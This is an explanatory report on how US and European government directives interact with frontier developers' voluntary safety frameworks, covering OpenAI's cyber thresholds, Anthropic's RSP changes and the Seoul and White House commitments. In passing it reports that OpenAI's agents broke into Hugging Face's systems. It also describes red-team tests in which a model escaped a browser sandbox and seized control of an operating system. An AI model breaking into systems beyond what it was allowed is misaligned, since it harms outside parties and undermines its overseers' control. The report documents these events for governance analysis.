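# Government directives and voluntary safety frameworks at frontier AI developers

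## What a safety framework promises and what a government can order

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2023, several of them have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, no company had published such a document before. Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary.

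Governments, above all the US federal government, have begun to intervene in decisions that developers' safety frameworks also cover. Officials have asked developers for early access to models, written conditions into contracts, cut a supplier off from federal business and invoked export law. The word "directive" covers all of these acts, although some are orders and others are only requests. A single product launch can now fall under both a company's promise and a government directive. Government pressure may strengthen such promises or give companies a reason to drop them, depending largely on exactly what the company promised and whether the official had the power to compel compliance.

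### OpenAI's cyber levels, part by part

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can trace a plausible path to severe harm, measure the capability, and show that the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

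There are two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" for models that greatly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for models that create an unprecedented one. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity and build working exploits for them across many hardened, important real-world systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

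OpenAI tests for these levels in two stages. It starts with automated evaluations, with scores fixed in advance that indicate a threshold may be near. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even then, it treats the score as a lower bound. Slower "deep dives" can follow, in which human experts or outside evaluators probe the model. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a judgment based on all the evidence, so a bad score does not by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything.

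The procedure produced its first Critical finding in September 2026, for a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a new test set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but these published examples concern very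 few. OpenAI therefore had to use judgment and chose the more cautious classification, though the wording would also have allowed the opposite decision.

If OpenAI finds that a model has reached the High level, its published safety framework commits it to security controls to protect the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached the Critical level, the framework commits it to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate to that level.

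It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept that last promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the company's determination that Astra might be Critical to 7 August. The company reported that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. In the 2025 document, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The rewrite was still in progress in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI published a web post setting out what a model at this level requires. If that post is what counts as "specifying" a standard, the smaller-scale training in August came before the standard was specified. If internal specifications count, OpenAI may not have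 broken the promise. The framework does not prescribe a form for the specification, and nobody outside the company is responsible for checking it.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match competitors' weaker safeguards, although OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

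Inside OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. The panel makes recommendations, but the chief executive or designee makes the decisions and may do so without the panel. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The panel also reviews proposed changes to the framework, which the leadership then accepts or rejects. The framework requires no notice period or outside consent for these changes. As an indication of how often such frameworks change, Anthropic lists eight versions of its RSP from September 2023 to May 2026, four of which took effect in 2026. Some of those changes were small clarifications, and one was a complete rewrite.

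OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for places where a law does apply. It is written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and its top cyber tier repeats the first document's Critical definition almost word for word. The legal department oversees amendments, and the company commits to publishing material ones, with its justification, within 30 days. But the top tier does not expressly require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI commits instead to withholding a model from deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it decides what is acceptable. Its most demanding promise, to halt development, therefore remains in the first document, which it can amend more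 freely.

### What a breach costs when no law stands behind the promise

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI handles its own breaches. Employees can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework sets no fines and gives outsiders no right to have a complaint heard.

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk minimal in every case and mentioned no outside penalty. The new version lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. The three-day delay was trivial,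 and Anthropic could have hidden it, but the same company committed the lapse, judged how serious it was and rewrote the rule.

The remaining consequences are indirect. Staff may object or leave, customers and reporters may notice, and a legislature may conclude that self-regulation has failed. Federal consumer law also forbids deceptive commercial statements, so a developer that lied about its testing could in principle face action by the Federal Trade Commission. But it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk than to show that it made a false statement of fact. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguards sections specify no level of assurance.

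That seems right about the text, but it may understate the effect on conduct. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the Critical finding came only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fear of another break-in could explain much of this caution, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

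### The state's instruments, from weakest to strongest

A government that wants a company to decide differently has six main instruments. The table ranks them by how strongly they bind a company under US law. The speeds listed are typical, not legal limits.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | How fast | Must it give reasons? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any official | Hours | No | Rarely; the company would have to show coercion |
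| Voluntary agreement | An agency, with the company's consent | Weeks to months | No; the two sides negotiate | Little to review, since the company consented |
| Contract condition | The purchasing agency, often on White House policy | With the next tender or amendment | Terms must be visible, seldom justified | Yes, through bid protests and contract claims |
| Exclusion from procurement | An agency or senior official with statutory power | Days to months | Usually a written finding, with exceptions for national security | Yes, and a judge can suspend it |
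| Order under an existing statute | The president or the agency that holds the power | Same day, if addressed to one company | Few, and the evidence may be secret | Narrowly for export control; more broadly under the Defense Production Act |
| New statute | Congress or a state legislature | Months to years | No; the debate is public | Yes, on constitutional grounds |

A government request has force only because of the company's relationship with the government. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes, so a threat presented as a request can be challenged in court. But the company has to sue, and a company that depends on the official's goodwill has good reasons not to.

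Agreements put voluntary testing in writing and make it somewhat more regular. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, recounts how the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under announced agreements from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the centre reported more than 40 assessments. The legal basis for all of this testing is the developers' consent, which can lapse.

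As a customer, however, the government can set terms through its contracts. Tillipman distinguishes between making participation in a testing scheme a "floor", without which a bid fails, and a "discriminator", which only improves a bidder's score. She thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and that it can later become a floor. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, which began as White House budget-office guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into statute. That took years and concerned ordinary security paperwork, so the precedent is only suggestive for frontier models.

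Federal contract terms can also reach a model developer that has not signed a federal contract. A main contractor that certifies compliance can face liability under the False Claims Act if a failure further down its supply chain makes the certificate false, so it passes the obligations on to its suppliers. Contract terms are also the easiest way to give a safety promise legal force. If an agency copied a sentence from a developer's framework into a contract, the developer could lose payment or the contract itself for breaching it.

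The government can also use the same purchasing power to penalize a company by excluding it. An agency can decline a bid, bar a supplier for misconduct or, under two statutes on supply chain risk, keep a company's products out of government systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, and Tillipman notes that a court had temporarily blocked the designation by June, which showed that judges can intervene quickly. By then, the commercial threat had already alarmed every other developer. Exclusion ranks below an order because it does not forbid a company from selling to other customers.

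Existing statutes let the government restrict private commerce directly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a product or technology abroad, and can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, requiring a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. The rules can also treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual duty to consult the public and from the statute that normally governs court review. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not merely that its decision was unreasonable.

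The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to get goods made and delivered. It lets the president require companies to fill national defence orders first, allocate scarce materials and services, and demand information from industry. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The power to demand information fits AI testing reasonably well. Using the act to force a developer to withhold a model or remove a safeguard would stretch its purpose, and a court might well refuse to allow it.

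A new statute is the most binding option but also the slowest. It can impose duties on companies that sell nothing to the government and export nothing, and a later administration cannot revoke it alone. While Congress decides whether to legislate, it can use lesser tools. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists subpoenas and oversight hearings.

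### Why an executive order does not bind a company by itself

Executive orders are missing from the table because they are instructions from the president to federal agencies, which must carry them out within the law. A private company is not part of the executive branch, so the president can command it only with a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because he had no such power. An executive order's effect on a company therefore depends on which instrument an agency uses to carry it out.

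Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, on AI and cybersecurity, gives orders to officials but only invites developers to cooperate. As Cooper and colleagues summarise it, the federal cybersecurity agency must issue binding security requirements for civilian government systems, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled hacking under existing laws. The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. It states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance clearance for releasing a model. A company can therefore decline to take part without breaking any law. If it does take part and officials treat it unfairly, the order gives it no remedy, because it creates no enforceable right under the standard closing clause that Tillipman points to.

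An order can nevertheless lead to a binding duty. Tillipman traces one example, Executive Order 14319, which told agencies to avoid what the administration calls "woke AI". The White House budget office turned the order into a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles". The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to add a clause on those principles to the relevant contracts, and extended the clause to subcontractors at every tier. It made compliance material to award and payment and warned that a violation could lead to termination. The duty comes from the contract that the developer or its customer signed, so it does not bind a developer with no federal business anywhere in its supply chain.

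### The product decisions at stake

Promises and directives alike come down to a handful of choices about a product:

- Release date. OpenAI delayed Astra, and in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, it cited the later GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards.
- Who gets access. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. An export rule or a list of approved partners works on the same choice.
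- Which functions are blocked. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work too.
- Data retention. A developer can only look for misuse across many conversations if it keeps them for a while, at some cost to privacy. Anthropic treated the question as a matter of safeguards and completed an internal report on it by April 2026.
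- Terms of use. These fix what customers may do with a model, whom the company will ban and how it checks identities. A government customer may want broader permission than the public gets.
- Withdrawal. A developer can take a model back after release, or a government can force it to. An export-control order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

Frameworks cover the first three in far more detail than withdrawal. OpenAI promises to check any evidence that its safeguards are failing and to review whether they suffice, but its Preparedness Framework does not commit it to withdrawing the model in the meantime. A government contract can change an agency's terms of use and the functions it receives without affecting the public product. An export order, however, restricts access, and a developer that cannot tell its foreign users from the rest may have to switch the model off for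 everyone.

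## 2023–2024: The first company promises and the first federal order

In spring 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT off the Italian market over privacy concerns. The US government, which had no AI statute to enforce, collected voluntary promises from companies that summer and in October ordered developers to report on their largest models.

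### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order requiring OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He acted under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, so the order was binding. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, also cites false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age filter on a service meant for users over 13.

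The authority had restricted data processing rather than access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could hardly serve Italians without processing their data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

On 11 April the authority set the conditions OpenAI had to meet to get the restriction lifted, and it published them the next day in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain on its website how ChatGPT used personal data, and show Italian users the explanation before they registered. It could no longer claim that a contract with its users entitled it to train on their data, and had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", another legal ground in the GDPR. It had to give anyone ChatGPT described wrongly, user or not, a way to get the data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.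 It also had to let people object to the use of their data in training. New users had to declare that they were over 18, and existing users had to pass an age gate.

Two demands had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for a proper age verification system, which had to be working by 30 September.

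ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. ANSA (2023) quoted the authority as saying that OpenAI had given more information to users and non-users in Europe and, in some cases, elsewhere. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also added a form Europeans could use to keep their chats out of its training data. One country's regulator had changed the product across Europe within a month, but the changes concerned notices and user rights and did not limit what the model could do.

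The authority had less leverage once the service was back. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, in part because the company had not run the campaign due in May 2023. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it and had not identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data. It found, too, that the company had neither an adequate privacy notice nor a way to check users' ages. OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, ruled the fine unlawful.

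The judge decided the case on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers to one lead authority in cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an office on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian authority had opened its penalty case. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. Under that opinion, any case still awaiting a final decision moves to the new lead authority. The judgment therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke privacy law, and the 2023 emergency order was not at issue.

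### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

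The July commitments covered only future models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so they did not apply to a company's next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these promises. It uses the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scores all 16 companies on public evidence available by the end of 2024. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

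| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, covering biological, chemical, cyber and other risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange of information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protection of unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insiders | 23% |
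| Third-party reporting | Bounties or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | Watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publication of capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy, bias and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and education about AI | 35% |

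Across all indicators, the average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% and the September group 45%. All of these companies had made essentially the same promises, so signing does not explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

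The score for provenance is high partly because half of the companies had no audio or image models, and most of these received full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did have such models still averaged 84%, the best result in the study.

Model weight security had the lowest average score, given as 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because one part of the paper gives Palantir no points and another gives it full marks. Either way, most companies published nothing that earned a point, and among the leading developers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft satisfied two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could document sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

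These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company received a zero if the researchers found no adequate public document from it, even if it was keeping the promise in private. No company had promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Secrecy about weight security is also reasonable, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. The low score there means that outsiders cannot verify the protection, which is a serious weakness in a public promise, but it does not show that the weights are unprotected.

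The method can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also had to interpret vague phrases. Two of them scored each case independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group then settled the rest.

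Above all, the study cannot show how the White House commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparable group of companies that refused to sign. A developer that had always tested its models would get the same credit as one that started because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report within six months what they did to meet each promise and what they would have done anyway.

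### The first frameworks

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, set out in advance which test results would make the company stop. The White House had asked companies to test for dangerous abilities and report them, but had not asked for this commitment. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3, which required much stronger security and deployment safeguards, was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet the safety standard that its models' abilities required. It also promised to test at least every three months, and whenever effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods)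 had grown fourfold.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated models from Low to Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower in every area, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

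Both companies wrote rules that could keep a product off the market, and both later changed those rules. OpenAI's 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion or uses the two lowest ratings. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it dropped its original pledge to pause.

The first frameworks also show that government pressure was not the only source of commitments. No official had ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to adopt a stopping rule. But Anthropic published its rule two months after the White House announcement, and OpenAI published its own seven weeks after the first federal order. Both could expect more regulation at the time. Either their stated concern about dangerous models or a wish to shape the coming rules would have led them to the same decision, and the public record does not show how much each motive contributed.

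### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one section required AI developers to report to the government, under its authority to collect information through the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

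It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous in this sense, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could write a better definition. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

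Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast internal connections. A cluster running constantly at that peak would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the peak.

For each model above the threshold, a developer had to tell Commerce about:

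- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had already run, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. How much a company had to report therefore depended on how much testing it had done.

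Commerce also could not approve or block a release under this section. A company could report alarming results, release the model the next day and still comply. The government would have needed another legal power to stop the release. The order did give officials early knowledge of who was training very large models and how well those companies protected them. The order went further than the White House commitments because it covered every company above the threshold and because the Defense Production Act makes wilful refusal to supply information a crime.

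Critics of the reporting requirement argued that Congress had written the act for defence production, not for routine oversight of commercial software. Defenders could point to the government's long use of the same power to survey industries important to national defence. No court ruled on the question. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports from developers, and in September Commerce proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. The department had not finalised the regulation when the administration changed.

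### Seoul: a promise to write frameworks

Governments next asked the rest of the industry to do what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including the main American developers, China's Zhipu.ai, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and France's Mistral. In the same release, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the commitments would promote wider use of practices like the company's Preparedness Framework.

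*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and describe what it would do if a model came too close to one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

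As written, this is the strongest promise of the period, and many more companies made it than had published frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds and needs to consult its home government only "as appropriate". It can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, so it could weaken its framework considerably and still claim to be keeping its promise.

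Four major developers had already agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

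Publication is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check. The evaluation non-profit METR had already compared the existing documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When METR (2025) updated the comparison in March 2025, a month after the deadline, it had nine more policies to examine, and it noted that companies such as IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. By then, more organisations had joined the original 16. Government encouragement and a fixed deadline appear to have spread a format that only a few companies had used before, although some might have adopted it anyway.

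METR looked for the same components in each policy: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment plans. This shows what companies wrote down. It is much harder to check whether they followed their policies when a valuable model approached a threshold, and the Seoul text named no one to do so.

### After the order: January 2025

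President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review agency actions taken under it and to suspend or undo those that conflicted with his AI policy. The Defense Production Act did not change, so as long as Congress keeps the act's information-gathering power in force, a later president could restore the reporting duty without new legislation.

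The voluntary safety practices survived the revocation of the order. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the White House commitments along with it. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give government testers access to models, and companies were still publishing new frameworks when the deadline set in Seoul passed three weeks after the revocation. Most companies kept these practices, which they could have dropped at once if they had adopted them only to satisfy the Biden administration. But they had other reasons to continue, including commercial customers, the coming European rules and the chance that some US state would legislate.

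The US government lost the power to require information from developers that did not volunteer it. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence on weight security, which neither officials nor the public had a general way to check under federal law after January 2025.

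## 2025–2026: Developers loosen their promises while legislatures make frameworks compulsory

In 2025 and 2026, leading developers made their strictest safety promises depend on what their competitors do. Over the same period, California, New York and the European Union began to legally require safety frameworks that had been voluntary. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

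### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer that holds back a dangerous model bears the cost alone, but the danger remains if a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Developers therefore write escape clauses into their frameworks.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's RSP had a narrow exception of this kind from the beginning. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version was much broader, covering any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. In a footnote to the May 2025 text, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that case, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".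 It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company applied them. It also warned that its adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The company revised the framework again in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for.

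In April 2025, OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements", but only after a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This escape clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which would have let Anthropic act while a competitor was still approaching a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, a minimum Anthropic had not set. But OpenAI did not promise to campaign for regulation if it used the clause.

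Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The disagreement is largely about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other models already pose. Suppose five developers release models that give an attacker the same help. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change little because the other four would remain, even though the five together created the entire danger. This reasoning may be correct for each company's own decision, but no company will hold back if they all follow it.

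### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that reached certain thresholds. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, Anthropic promised to replace the model with a less capable one or, for a security failure, to delete its weights. It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable as that one until security met the ASL-3 standard. The pause did not apply if only the safeguards against misuse were missing.

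Under its old policy, Anthropic promised specific safeguards and said it would stop training if it could not provide them. Semafor overstated this by summarising it as a promise to stop training unless Anthropic could be certain that its AI would be safe.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. The company writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

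| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Significant help for expert teams with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend the same protections to more uses and warn policymakers about specific threats | The same argument, but covering well-resourced attackers as well |
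| Opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and the company's monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and an outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own conduct |

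The largest change concerns security. The old policy would have required Anthropic to meet a higher security standard as its models improved. GovAI equates that standard with Security Level 4 from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Version 3.0 includes the standard only among its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better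 safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only if it has a significant lead or if all its competitors are careful, so neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. The company uses this situation to justify the rewrite, so the promise to delay no longer applies where competitive pressure is strongest. But Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections in every case, and GovAI stresses that the rewrite lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

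### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it considered it likely enough to prepare for.

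Anthropic also cited its own experience. It had expected that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests does not prove that a model helps anyone make a weapon. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

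Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help once the required safeguards became too demanding for one company. The company says federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. It cites RAND's judgement that the highest security level, designed to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

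Ambiguous tests are a reason to define thresholds differently or to require safeguards earlier, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. But ambiguity is not a reason to proceed once a company knows its safeguards are inadequate. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends on the claims about competitors and the cost of the higher standards. Both claims are plausible, but a company that simply did not want to stop would also make them.

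According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. For example, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold known as AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the duty.

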